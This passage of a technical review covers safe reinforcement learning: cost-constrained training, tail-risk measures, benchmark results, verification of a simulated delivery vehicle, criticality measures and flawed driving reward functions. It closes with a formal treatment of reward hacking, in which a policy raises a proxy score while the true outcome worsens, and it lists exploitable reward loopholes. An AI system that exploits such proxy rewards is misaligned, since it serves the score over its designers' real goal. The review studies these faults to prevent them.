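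A score just below the baseline may reflect nothing worse than a broken vase. To measure how bad a result is, Marklund and colleagues add a second reference point, the orthogonal value. This is the expected value of a course of events that has no connection with what people want, as if the benefits of past human work had disappeared. With $V^{\emptyset}$ for the baseline and $V^{\perp}$ for the orthogonal value, performance $V$ is catastrophic to degree $\eta$ if

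$$V \le \eta\, V^{\perp} + (1-\eta)\, V^{\emptyset}$$

In the worked example, a simple grid world, the baseline is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. A policy with an expected value of 3.9 has undone half the benefit, so it is catastrophic to degree 0.5. The degree is measured relative to the baseline and the orthogonal value, so it stays the same if we add a constant to every reward or multiply every reward by the same positive number.

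The definition is hard to use in practice because it depends on what the designer wants, which the training reward may not express, and because the orthogonal value is difficult to calculate outside toy examples. It also uses expected values, so this average would hide B's collision just as the first one did.

### A separate limit on violations

Safe reinforcement learning covers methods that build safety into training. Most of them record violations as a separate cost instead of subtracting them from the reward. If $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$, the aim is to find the policy that satisfies

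$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d$$

Researchers often discount both sums. Extra reward can no longer make up for a cost above the limit $d$, but the policy may incur costs up to $d$ if doing so earns more reward.

Many of these methods still put a price on violations during training, but they adjust it automatically. After each round of training, the price $\lambda$ changes according to

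$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta_\lambda\,(J_c - d)\big)$$

where $J_c$ is the policy's average cost and $\eta_\lambda$ sets the speed of adjustment. The price rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under. If a collision costs 1 and the limit is one collision in 10,000 episodes, B is over the limit, so the price keeps rising. Once it passes 1,888, on top of the 100 already in the reward, A scores higher.

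Giving cost a fixed weight works much less well than adjusting the weight. Tomilin and colleagues tested PPOCost, which subtracts the cost from the reward with a weight of 1. With a limit of 25, its average cost was 1 on a task where a humanoid robot must obey a speed limit, and 151 on a task where a robot pushes a block past hazards. The same weight was stricter than necessary on the first task and far too lenient on the second. PPOCost met the limit in 12 of 24 tests (eight tasks at three levels of difficulty), whereas PPOLag, which adjusts the weight, met it in 23.

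### Average cost and the worst episodes

A limit on expected cost does not limit the cost of any single episode. Suppose each step in a hazard costs 1, episodes last 1,000 steps and the limit is 25. Policy C spends 20 steps in a hazard in every episode. Policy D avoids hazards in 49 out of 50 episodes and spends all 1,000 steps of the other one in a hazard. Both policies have an expected cost of 20 per episode, so both meet the limit.

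| | Policy C | Policy D |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 20 | 20 |
| Probability of any contact with a hazard | 100% | 2% |
| Probability that an episode costs more than 25 | 0% | 2% |
| Mean cost of the worst 1% of episodes | 20 | 1,000 |

Both policies meet the limit. If the hazard is a patch of rough ground, D may be preferable, but if it is a fire, 1,000 steps could destroy the robot.

The limit does provide a weak guarantee. Because costs are never negative, Markov's inequality gives

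$$\Pr(\text{cost} \ge x) \le \frac{d}{x}$$

With a limit of 25, at most 2.5% of episodes can cost 1,000 or more. D comes close to that maximum.

One remedy is to limit the probability of a violation directly, which researchers call a chance constraint:

$$\Pr\Big(\sum_t c_t > 0\Big) \le \delta$$

This constraint, like an aviation target, limits how often a defined event may happen but does not account for how bad the event is. D looks far better than C under this constraint, although only D has episodes that could destroy the robot. Counting an episode as a violation only if its cost exceeds 25 reverses the order.

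Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, takes severity into account by averaging only the worst outcomes. For accrued reward $G$ and a tail that contains a share $\alpha$ of episodes, it is

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha q_u(G)\,du$$

where $q_u(G)$ is the reward that a share $u$ of episodes fall at or below. At $\alpha$ = 1%, CVaR is the mean of the worst 1% of episodes. Out of 1,000 episodes, B's worst ten contain one collision and nine ordinary trips, so its CVaR is (−100 + 9 × 12) / 10, or 0.8.

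These measures give different verdicts on A and B:

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accrued reward | 10 | 11.9 | B is better |
| Expected collisions per episode, limit 0.01 | 0 | 0.001 | Both pass |
| Expected collisions per episode, limit 0.0001 | 0 | 0.001 | Only A passes |
| Probability of a collision, limit 0.0001 | 0 | 0.001 | Only A passes |
| Mean of the worst 10% of episodes | 10 | 10.9 | B is better |
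| Mean of the worst 1% of episodes | 10 | 0.8 | A is better |
| Mean of the worst 0.1% of episodes | 10 | −100 | A is better |

The expected number of collisions equals the probability of one here because no episode has more than one collision.

Every remedy depends on a number that somebody has to choose, and that number should come from the hazard analysis. CVaR ranks A above B only if the tail is narrower than 5.6%. If B crashed once in a million episodes, the tail would have to be narrower than 0.0056%. A team using the worst 1% would then choose B without noticing the collisions.

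Measuring narrow tails also takes many test episodes. The worst 1% of 128 episodes is a single episode. By the rule of three, confirming that collisions occur in at most one in 10,000 episodes takes about 30,000 collision-free episodes.

### Benchmarks where reward and safety disagree

Tomilin and colleagues compared seven safe methods with PPO and used only the limit on expected cost. For the easiest version of the humanoid's speed-limit task, the results in order of reward were:

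| Method | How it handles cost | Average reward | Average cost (limit 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 5,376 | 1,153 |
| PPOSauté | Tells the policy how much allowance is left | 2,867 | 481 |
| CRPO | Alternates between raising reward and lowering cost | 2,824 | 29 |
| PPOLag | Adjusts the price of violations | 2,443 | 12 |
| PPOPID | Adjusts the price with less overshoot | 2,416 | 14 |
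| PPOCost | Uses a fixed price | 2,221 | 1 |
| P3O | Raises the penalty while the policy is over the limit | 1,626 | 19 |
| FOCOPS | Restricts each change to the policy | 228 | 3 |

The three methods with the highest rewards all broke the limit. Choosing by cost alone would not work well either, because FOCOPS had a very low cost but barely learned the task.

More reward doesn't always require more risk. In the easiest block-pushing task, PPO and FOCOPS earned almost the same reward (64.5 and 64.3), but their costs were 228 and 24. Somebody who saw only the rewards would think the two policies were interchangeable.

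Across all 24 tests, P3O had the highest reward among methods that met the cost limit eight times, more than any other method. But it met the limit in only 17 tests, while PPOLag met it in 23 and had the highest reward in just two. These rankings are sensitive to details. In the easiest Point Goal task, FOCOPS counts as unsafe with a cost of 25.1 and PPOLag as safe with 24.9, a difference too small to matter. Changing one training setting raised the block-pushing rewards of three methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which put them ahead of FOCOPS. Costs mostly stayed near the limit whatever the settings, so the benchmark shows more reliably which methods control cost than which earn the most reward.

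Belouadah and colleagues found similar conflicts when they compared CSPO with 11 other methods. In a task where a simulated car has to press buttons, a method called IPO earned the highest reward, 1.13, but its cost was 34.7, well over the limit of 25. CSPO earned 0.70 at a cost of 23.4. With five training runs each, the uncertainty in the rewards is large (±0.76 for IPO and ±0.32 for CSPO), so IPO may not really earn more, but the difference in cost is much clearer.

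The reported figures are interquartile means, which leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the results. This sensibly stops a few lucky runs from dominating a comparison of rewards, but when applied to costs, it discards the worst quarter, which a safety engineer would most want to see.

*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) also reports that FOCOPS and another method, PCPO, earned more than the paper's own method but struggled to meet the limit on two running robots, Ant and HalfCheetah. But Belouadah and colleagues found that FOCOPS met the limit on HalfCheetah, with a cost of 20.3, and earned over 40% more than CSPO. A method's safety record on one benchmark may not hold in a different team's set-up.

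Ramanujam and colleagues warn that a single score can obscure the trade-off between reward and violations. They first look for policies that no rival beats on both counts, known as Pareto-efficient policies. They then compare these using

$$S_w = w\,\tilde{R} - (1-w)\,\tilde{C}$$

where $\tilde{R}$ and $\tilde{C}$ are reward and violations rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and they vary the weight $w$ from 0 to 1 to see how the ranking changes. This is more informative than one fixed weight, but a Pareto-efficient policy is not necessarily safe. The method TRPOLag was Pareto-efficient in seven problems and met the cost limit in only five. The rescaling can also shrink large differences in violations, which they acknowledge sometimes favours methods with high rewards.

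They also found large differences between training and test results. On a maintenance-scheduling problem for industrial compressors, for example, the costs of P3O and FOCOPS changed by more than 100 points and more than 30% between the last round of training and the final test. Each test had only ten episodes, and a policy like B would have a 99% chance of completing all ten without a collision.

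### Violations during training

A final score describes only the finished policy. If training takes place on a real machine, the damage done along the way also counts. Tomilin and colleagues measure it by the average amount by which a policy exceeds the limit over the whole of training, as a fraction of the limit:

$$\text{CumViol} = \frac{1}{d\,(T_1 - T_0)} \int_{T_0}^{T_1} \max\big(C(t) - d,\, 0\big)\,dt$$

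Here $C(t)$ is the policy's average cost per episode after $t$ training steps, and training runs from $T_0$ to $T_1$. A value of 0.5 means the cost exceeded the limit by half the limit on average. The formula counts periods below the limit as zero, so they can't cancel periods above it.

They calculated this for four of the methods. On the humanoid's speed-limit task, all four met the limit by the end, but three had broken it during training. P3O exceeded the limit by more than 100% on average. It also learned fastest overall, so a team that looked only at learning speed and final results would probably favour the method that exceeded the limit the most during training.

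Belouadah and colleagues instead measure how often a policy is over the limit and how many rounds of training it needs to get back under. They start counting only after the first 30% of training, which leaves out the period when a policy has learned the least about what is dangerous. This is reasonable for comparing how steadily the methods settle, but it would understate the harm to a real robot.

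*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) requires the policy to meet the expected-cost limit in every training episode. The method keeps a set of models of how the machine might behave, all consistent with the data so far, and accepts a policy only if it meets the limit under every model. As data accumulates, the models converge and the policy can take routes it previously had to avoid. In two simulated balancing tasks, the method kept the policy within the limit throughout, whereas checking only the average of the models led to violations.

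They also tested it on a remote-controlled race car driving around a pile of tyres. They measured cost as the kinetic energy lost in collisions, which has a direct physical meaning. The car started with a policy learned from recorded drives, then improved its reward while staying within the limit. A version that used only an average cost estimate had higher costs during training. The experiment shows that the method can work on a real machine, but its three training runs are too few to estimate how often the method would fail.

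The mathematical guarantee holds with high probability, and only if engineers already have a policy that is safe under every plausible model and know how wrong their initial model could be. It covers only the expected cost of each episode, so a single episode can still exceed the limit. Limits on each individual state would prevent this, but Vignola and colleagues leave them to future work.

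## Testing a learned controller against its safety requirements

A limit on violations during training can make a policy safer, but testers still have to check the finished policy against each safety requirement. In an example from the University of York, a simulated delivery vehicle seemed to meet all three of its requirements on randomly arranged trips. When testers started it near an obstacle, it spent too long in unsafe areas, and the team sent the design back.

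### A delivery vehicle with three requirements

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* adapts AMLAS, a process for building safety cases, to learned policies and calls the result AMLAS-RL. Its example vehicle steers by turning two wheels at different speeds. On each trip, it must reach a goal in an area with one obstacle and eight unsafe zones, all placed at random. The zones stand for anything that harms the cargo gradually, such as radiation. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per step, even when it stands still.

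The York team set three requirements, based on the vehicle's purpose and a hazard study:

- The vehicle reaches the goal with energy left in at least 60% of trips.
- It spends no more than 20 steps of a trip in unsafe zones, because longer exposure could damage the cargo.
- It collides with the obstacle in no more than 10% of trips, because retrieving a damaged vehicle puts people at risk.

The 60% figure is closer to an operational goal than to a safety requirement, although the paper lists it with the others. All three describe whole trips, because the policy controls everything the vehicle does.

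### A reward without the limits

The training reward gives points for progress towards the goal, subtracts 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and subtracts 10 for a collision. Progress in the middle of a trip cancels out, as it did for the robot in Point Goal, so the undiscounted total is

$$G = \beta\,(D_{\text{start}} - D_{\text{end}}) - 0.1\,u - 10\,k$$

Here $D$ is the distance to the goal, $\beta$ is a constant, $u$ is the number of unsafe steps, and $k$ is 1 if the vehicle collides and 0 if it doesn't.

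The formula therefore deducts as much for one collision as for 100 unsafe steps, which is five times the limit for a whole trip. The paper does not derive that ratio from the hazard study. The formula also leaves out the limit of 20 steps, so it deducts 0.1 for the 21st unsafe step, just as it does for the first. Two trips with 0 and 40 unsafe steps lose the same number of points as two trips with 20 each, but only the trip with 40 breaks the requirement.

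The reward also doesn't account for the energy limit. Training episodes could last 500 steps to let the vehicle explore, but a real vehicle would run out of energy at step 250. Without discounting, arriving at step 400 earns as much as arriving at step 100.

### Four sets of results

A development team trained the policy and tested it on 1,000 random trips. A separate verification team then ran 500 random trips and 250 trips that began between 0.2 and 0.3 metres from the obstacle. It also ran 5,000 trips to build a mathematical model of the vehicle's behaviour.

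| | Requirement | Internal test, 1,000 random trips | Verification, 500 random trips | Model built from 5,000 trips | Verification, 250 trips starting near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal with energy left | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 60.4% | 57.6% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 in a trip | 15.94 | 15.51 | 17.52 | 23.48 |
| Collisions | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 5.8% | 7.6% |

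(The figure of 7.56% can't be an exact count, because 1,000 trips with 75 or 76 collisions would give 7.5% or 7.6%.)

The York team judged that the vehicle generally met the requirements, but that near the obstacle it failed those on reaching the goal and on unsafe zones. The team advised returning to the stage where developers plan training and testing. In supervised learning, developers collect data at that stage, but a reinforcement learning policy generates its own data as it acts, so the training plan determines which situations it trains on. Random starting positions may have placed this vehicle near the obstacle too rarely.

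### What the numbers support

The success rates are too close to 60% to settle anything. These are the 95% confidence intervals:

| Trips | Reached the goal | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random | 57% to 63% | 6% to 9% |
| 500 random | 56% to 65% | 4% to 8% |
| 250 near the obstacle | 51% to 64% | 5% to 12% |

All three intervals for success include 60%, so neither the random trips nor the trips near the obstacle show whether the policy meets the requirement. If the true rate is 60.4%, the team would need about 40,000 trips for an even chance of showing that it is above 60%. That many trips are feasible in a simulator, but training a policy that exceeds the requirement by a wider margin would be simpler.

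The 60% requirement covers all of the vehicle's trips, and only some of them start near the obstacle. Even if the true success rate from those starts is 57.6%, the overall rate could still be 60%. If the vehicle has to succeed 60% of the time from every kind of start, the requirement should state that.

The evidence on collisions is better, since both sets of random trips indicate a rate below 10%, though the smaller test near the obstacle is inconclusive. Meeting these requirements would still not make the vehicle reliable for deliveries. A rate of 7.56% means a collision about every 13 trips, and the vehicle ran out of energy on about 32% of the internal trips.

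The average is the wrong measure for the unsafe zones because it can hide trips far above the limit, as it did for policy D. If the vehicle spent 5 steps in unsafe zones on 80% of trips and 60 steps on the rest, the average would be 16, close to the reported 15.94. By Markov's inequality, the reported average guarantees only that the vehicle spent 21 or more steps in the zones on at most 76% of trips.

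An average above the limit is more informative. If 250 trips average 23.48 unsafe steps, at least one trip must have exceeded 20. The requirement allows no exceptions, so the vehicle broke it. The unsafe steps, not the success rate, justified the York team's decision to send the design back. The team could have tested this requirement directly by counting the trips with more than 20 unsafe steps.

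### The limits of the model check

Probabilistic model checking calculates how likely a system is to satisfy a formally stated property. The verification team described each moment of a trip as a state made up of a few facts, such as the energy left and the distances to the obstacle and the unsafe zones. The team used the 5,000 trips to estimate the probability of moving from each state to the next, and the PRISM software then calculated the results for whole trips.

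This calculation adds less evidence than it seems to. If a team estimates the probabilities by counting moves, and the model starts from the same mix of states as the trips did, the calculated success rate, collision rate and average exposure equal the plain averages over the 5,000 trips. Even with that many trips, the interval around 60.4% runs from 59.0% to 61.8%, which includes 60%.

Model checking is more useful for questions that an average can't answer. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a rule that an agent must not reach an unsafe position within 30 steps. For the delivery vehicle, the team could add a running count of unsafe steps, $u$, to each state and check

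$$\Pr(u \text{ ever exceeds } 20) \le \delta$$

Someone would have to choose $\delta$, the share of trips allowed to break the limit. The property the York team checked was again the average number of unsafe steps.

If engineers model the environment without fixing a policy, a model checker can also find the highest success rate any policy could achieve. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) uses this maximum as a reference for judging policies. For the delivery vehicle, the maximum would help show whether the failed trips were avoidable or the energy supply was too small for some layouts.

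The York paper defines state 2 as a collision and state 3 as reaching the goal, but the formulas for its properties swap them. As written, they require the vehicle to crash on at least 60% of trips and reach the goal on no more than 10%. The reported results fit the intended meaning, so the error probably affects only the printed formulas. The reward formula also has an error. It subtracts penalties that are already negative, which would reward violations. In a real safety case, a reviewer would need to compare the property and reward formulas with the code.

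### Accrued reward in training and in verification

Accrued reward was still useful during training. The development team planned to track it alongside successes, collisions and time in unsafe zones, to see whether the policy was learning and when it had stopped improving. AMLAS-RL advises teams to assume that they can learn little else about behaviour from the reward.

Near the obstacle, the vehicle spent about 7.5 more steps per trip in unsafe zones than in the internal test, which lowers the average reward by 0.75. An increase in collisions from 7.6% to 15.1% would have lowered it by the same amount, so someone who saw only the total reward could not tell which requirement the vehicle had broken. If developers train several candidates with different reward functions, the totals are also not on the same scale, and only separate measures of each requirement allow a fair comparison.

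AMLAS-RL also keeps the verification plan hidden from the developers while they build the system. Otherwise they could adjust the policy, even unintentionally, until it passed those tests. The hidden plan included the runs that started near the obstacle, in which the vehicle's average exposure exceeded the limit.

### Choosing dangerous starts

The York testers chose difficult starts by their distance from the obstacle. *RL-STPA* derives its tests from a hazard analysis instead. For the forest delivery drone, the analysts divided the mission into navigation, obstacle avoidance and landing. For obstacle avoidance, they considered four ways the drone's actions could cause harm: it could swerve when there was no obstacle, or react to a real one too late, too weakly or not at all. They then varied the conditions that could cause these failures, such as the wind and the arrangement of trees. The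 method also covers sensor noise and delayed controls. It is more systematic than choosing starts by distance, but it relies on experts to divide up the mission and can still miss rare combinations.

Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, explain why a search guided by reward, which tests more cases like those that scored badly, often fails for a well-trained policy. In Cart Pole, a task in which a moving cart balances a pole, every successful episode earns exactly 500 points, so the score doesn't show which ones nearly failed.

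Lin and colleagues tried starting with the cases that people would expect to be hardest, such as a pole that is already tilting, and then spreading later tests evenly over the remaining possibilities. They used policies that failed in fewer than 500 of 100,000 random tests and counted the tests needed to find a first failure:

| Task | Random tests | A reward-guided method (MDPFuzz) | Hardest cases first |
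|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 492 | 2,341 | 63 |
| Lunar Lander | 533 | 616 | 70 |
| Mountain Car | 2,177 | 96 | 444 |
| Humanoid | 1,261 | 1,268 | 525 |

The reward-guided method was slower than random testing on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and no faster on Humanoid, even though these counts exclude the 2,000 preparatory runs it needs. It was faster on Mountain Car, where low-scoring successes surrounded the failures. The failures there were also some distance from the starting states that Lin and colleagues had expected to be hardest. Their method also spreads tests out because earlier research had found that a policy can succeed at a difficult task and still fail at an easier one.

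Targeted tests can find failures quickly, but they do not measure how often failures happen in use. To estimate that rate, a team also needs random tests drawn from the operational profile.

Tests also can't cover every possible input. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes tools that examine a whole range of inputs at once. Such a tool might prove that a robot with an obstacle directly ahead never chooses to drive forward, as long as sensor noise stays within a given limit. Other tools map the inputs for which a policy would choose an unsafe action, which gives testers dangerous situations to start from. On one benchmark, an exact map took 6,352 seconds, while an approximate method found 90.5% of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds with an error of 0.06%.

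Most of these tools check one decision at a time. As Marzari and colleagues point out, a policy can pass at every step and still become unsafe over a long run as small errors add up. Checking single decisions also can't verify the delivery vehicle's 20-step limit, since no single step breaks it. Other tools follow the policy and its environment over many steps, but the calculations grow rapidly, and estimating the probability of rare events over long runs remains an open problem.

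### A safety argument for a system that keeps learning

Test results become part of a safety case only when an argument connects them to a claim. Bragg and Habli (2018) outlined such an argument in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, seven years before AMLAS-RL. They had in mind a system that continues to learn in use, so the policy tested before deployment may later change.

Their main claim is that the system is acceptably safe in a stated environment. They support it by covering each condition the system could be in:

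- It is operating in a safe configuration.
- It is changing its behaviour through learning, without introducing new hazards.
- It is moving safely towards a fail-safe state because it can no longer operate safely.
- It is in the fail-safe state, with limited functions.

The York tests concern only the first of these, because the vehicle's policy was fixed after training. The others would leave a gap if applied to the vehicle, because stopping is an obvious fail-safe state, but a vehicle that stops inside an unsafe zone keeps exposing its cargo. It would first have to drive out, possibly using the same policy that had just failed. The York team suggests adding a shield, which replaces a dangerous action with a known safe one.

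Bragg and Habli also want the system to monitor leading indicators, which are signs that it is drifting towards danger before an accident happens. They recognise that tight restrictions on what the system may learn rule out some dangerous behaviour, but may also prevent it from discovering a safer way to act than its designers knew. They suggest using simulation to let the system make mistakes harmlessly, though the simulator may differ from the real world.

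Their outline leaves the evidence for each claim to later work, so it can't show that any particular system is safe. AMLAS-RL supplies much of the missing detail for a fixed policy. If the policy keeps learning in use, a team would still need to show that each update is safe, and repeating the full set of tests after every change would be slow.

### Locating the steps where a wrong action matters most

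A trip contains hundreds of decisions, most of which hardly affect the outcome. Criticality measures try to find the exceptions, so that testers can start there and human supervisors know when to pay attention. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, define the criticality of step $t$ as the reward that a policy would be expected to lose if it acted at random for the next $n$ steps:

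$$c(t,n) = \mathbb{E}[G \mid \text{policy}] - \mathbb{E}[G \mid n \text{ random actions from step } t]$$

In this formula, $G$ is the discounted reward from step $t$ onwards. Calculating it takes many simulated continuations, which is too slow during operation, so Grushin and colleagues use a quick substitute, the gap between the policy's ratings of its best and worst available actions. They use 1,000 episodes to work out how this gap relates to the true value, then convert the gap into a safety margin. The margin is the number of random actions the policy can take before the expected loss exceeds a chosen tolerance, with about 95% confidence.

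The method was tested on Beamrider, an Atari shooting game. For a policy trained with the A3C algorithm and a tolerance of half a point, the margin averaged 3.1 actions over a whole game but 0.5 just before the policy lost its ship. In 47% of losses, the last step was among the 5% of steps that the quick substitute rated most critical. The share was 22% for a policy trained with APE-X.

Grushin and colleagues suggest that supervising 5% of decisions could prevent almost half of the losses. This estimate is optimistic because the supervisor would have to react within one step and know a better action. With the APE-X policy, the supervisor also would not be watching before 78% of the losses.

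The definition has a more basic problem when the policy itself is at fault. If the delivery vehicle is about to drive into the obstacle, random steering might save it, so its criticality would be low or even negative when it most needs help. Grushin and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the quick substitute, which often stays high because the policy has learned that choices matter in similar situations. Criticality also depends on how the reward weights different failures. For the delivery vehicle, 20 extra steps in unsafe zones would count only a fifth as much as a collision, although they could break a requirement by themselves.

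Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, measure the effect on task failure instead. They study robots that learn by copying human demonstrations, and they look for the most damaging small error instead of averaging over random actions. If $F(s,a)$ is a learned score that rises as failure becomes more likely after action $a$ in state $s$, the criticality is

$$C(s) = \max_{|\delta| \le \epsilon} F(s, a+\delta) - F(s,a)$$

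where $\delta$ is an error no larger than $\epsilon$. When a robot picks up a hammer, this measure peaks while the gripper is lining up with the handle, before it touches anything. Two older measures based on the policy's ratings of its actions missed that moment and peaked during contact.

The researchers gave critical steps more weight in training to test whether the measure identifies the right moments. Average success over four simulated tasks rose from 48.5% to 61.5%, although one task, inserting a peg, did not improve. Weighting steps by how close the robot's hand was to the object lowered average success to 2%, which suggests that distance alone can be a poor guide to danger. On a real robot, success rose from 56% to 76% at stacking cubes and from 56% to 88% at hanging a roll of tape. With 25 attempts per policy, only the improvement with the tape is clear.

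Finding a robot's most damaging errors means making it fail on purpose, which can be expensive outside a simulator. *DiVeR* (2026) avoids this by sampling several actions from the robot's policy and measuring how much they differ, on the assumption that they differ more when a decision is important. Its scores correlate with criticality measured by running the alternative actions. But a policy that is consistently wrong would produce similar actions every time, so the method could rate a serious mistake as unimportant.

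## When the reward function misstates the operational goal

The York delivery vehicle's reward function weighted collisions relative to unsafe steps, but the paper did not derive that weighting from the hazard study. If the score for a single step is wrong, combining the scores differently can't correct it. The policy that accrues the most reward may then serve the operational goal badly, even if the simulator is perfect and the average doesn't obscure a rare disaster.

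### Faults in driving rewards

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers from 2017 to 2020 on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of the reward functions in detail, mostly by writing to their designers. In 13 of the 19 papers they found reward shaping, which means rewarding behaviour that the designer expects to help, in addition to the outcomes that matter. For example, designers rewarded overtaking, or penalised steering, changing lanes or leaving the centre of the lane. The behaviour this encourages often accompanies good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver.

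Designers shape rewards because a policy learns slowly if its only reward comes at the end of a long drive. There is a safe way to do it. The designer gives each state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, such as minus the distance still to go, and adds this to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

As in the Point Goal task, the terms in the middle of the trip cancel. If $\Phi$ is zero at the end of every episode, shaping changes the total by the same amount for every policy with the same starting point, so the best policy stays the best. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied in detail, eight used shaping, and none discussed this or any other guarantee.

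A reward function can also leave out an outcome. If it has no term for passenger comfort, the policy may brake and accelerate hard. In other cases, the reward function includes a term for the outcome but measures the wrong thing. If a taxi earns reward for the share of the route it covers, one that always drops its passengers off halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest.

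Bad trade-offs in a reward function are easy to miss until someone calculates them. Under a reward function by Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka (2019), a car driving at the speed with the highest reward gains about 5 points every tenth of a second and loses 10 for a collision, so about 0.2 seconds of driving at that speed offsets a collision.

A loophole lets a policy collect reward through behaviour that nobody wanted, such as driving in circles to earn points for progress repeatedly. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) rewarded a car for keeping its distance from other vehicles, and on an empty road their formula gives 7.5 points a second. A one-kilometre trip accrues about 550 points at 60 km/h and about 1,000 at 30 km/h, because the slower trip lasts twice as long. The formula penalises the car for missing its target speed, but the policy sets that target. The reward function that came with the CARLA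 simulator in 2017 has a different loophole. The car loses 2 points for driving fully onto the pavement and regains them when it leaves, so the cancellation that makes shaping harmless also removes the penalty.

These loopholes follow from the reward formulas, but a policy might never learn to use them. Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, perhaps because designers had removed them through tuning. All eight teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the policy behaved well. This can fit the reward to one algorithm and one length of training, with unknown effects when either changes.

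### A certain crash and a parked car

For nine of the ten reward functions, Knox and colleagues could estimate the total reward for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway and for one that stays parked. Anyone would choose the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions give the crash a higher total. One of the seven was for a racing game, where a crash hurts nobody, which leaves six of eight for road driving. The two that did not favor the crash were by Isele and colleagues (2018), for crossing intersections, and Cai and colleagues (2019), for driving through crowds.

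| Reward function | Crash halfway | Parked | Successful trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| CARLA | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Wang and colleagues | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Isele and colleagues | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Cai and colleagues | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

The totals rest on assumptions about speed and trip length, but most of the gaps are far too wide for those to matter.

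Passing this test proves little, because it only rules out a certain crash. Knox and colleagues therefore also calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked would score higher. For the intersection reward, the steps are:

1. Let $p$ be the share of trips that succeed, and set the average score for driving equal to the score for staying parked: $0.8p - 10.1(1-p) = -1$. This gives $p = 9.1/10.9$, or about 0.835.
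2. Convert that into successful trips per crash: $p/(1-p) \approx 5.06$.
3. Add the half trip that ends in the crash, and multiply by the length of a trip, about 20 metres: $5.56 \times 20 \approx 111$ metres.

Under this reward function, a car that crashes every 111 metres earns the same reward as a parked one, and a car that crashes slightly less often earns more.

The crowd-driving reward rates driving above parking as long as the car travels more than 1.02 km per crash. (The paper prints −515.71 as the total for the crash, which leaves out the speed term, but the reported distance matches −2,342.) By Knox and colleagues' rough estimate, a car at that threshold crashes 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. The comparison is a little unfair, since the human figure covers only crashes reported to the police and the car in the crowd moves at walking pace. The reward's collision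 penalty grows with the square of speed, so for a crash at 10 metres per second, with everything else unchanged, the threshold would be about 45 km. That is still far short of the roughly 2,000 km per crash that the estimate implies for the drunk teenager.

The intersection reward's collision penalty would have to rise from 10 to about 180,000 to require 2,000 km between crashes. With a penalty that large, a policy that still drives badly can learn never to move. Knox and colleagues therefore suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

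### Comparing whole rankings

The review's counts describe papers from 2017 to 2020, not current practice. Designers can now ask a large language model to write the reward function. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling*, tested this on three simulated tasks, one of which was highway driving. They chose a reward function to stand for the truth and measured how similarly the written one ranked 500 trajectories. Their measure is the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which without ties is

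$$\text{TAC} = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A score of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means they are reversed. Even with an extremely detailed description of the true reward, the language model often scored no better than it did with no description.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did better with a method that first prompts a language model for measurable features, such as the number of collisions, and then learns their weights from choices between pairs of imagined trips. This result supports using comparisons to set trade-offs, since people often find it easier to say which of two trips is better than to put a number on each. However, a formula or a language model made the choices in these experiments, rather than people. The work also doesn't show whether the driving rewards that designers wrote in 2025 and 2026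 are better than those in the earlier review.

A reward function can have a high coefficient and still have the most dangerous fault. Suppose five of 500 trajectories end in a crash, and a reward function ranks those five best instead of worst but orders every other pair correctly. It gets only 2,475 of the 124,750 pairs wrong, so its coefficient is 0.96. Comparing one crash with one parked car would reveal the fault.

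### How a higher proxy score can mean a worse result

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when it is safe to optimise a proxy, meaning a reward function that stands in for the true one. They call the pair hackable if some change of policy from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises one score and lowers the other:

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

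In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point under the true reward. If the proxy reward counts only the attic, cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although it is worth half as much. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, the problem seems to disappear, because no set of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

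It returns once policies can be random. Suppose policy X cleans only the attic, on 60% of days, while policy Y cleans the kitchen every day and the attic on 50% of days:

| | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Policy X | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Policy Y | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Switching from Y to X raises the proxy score and cuts the true one by more than half.

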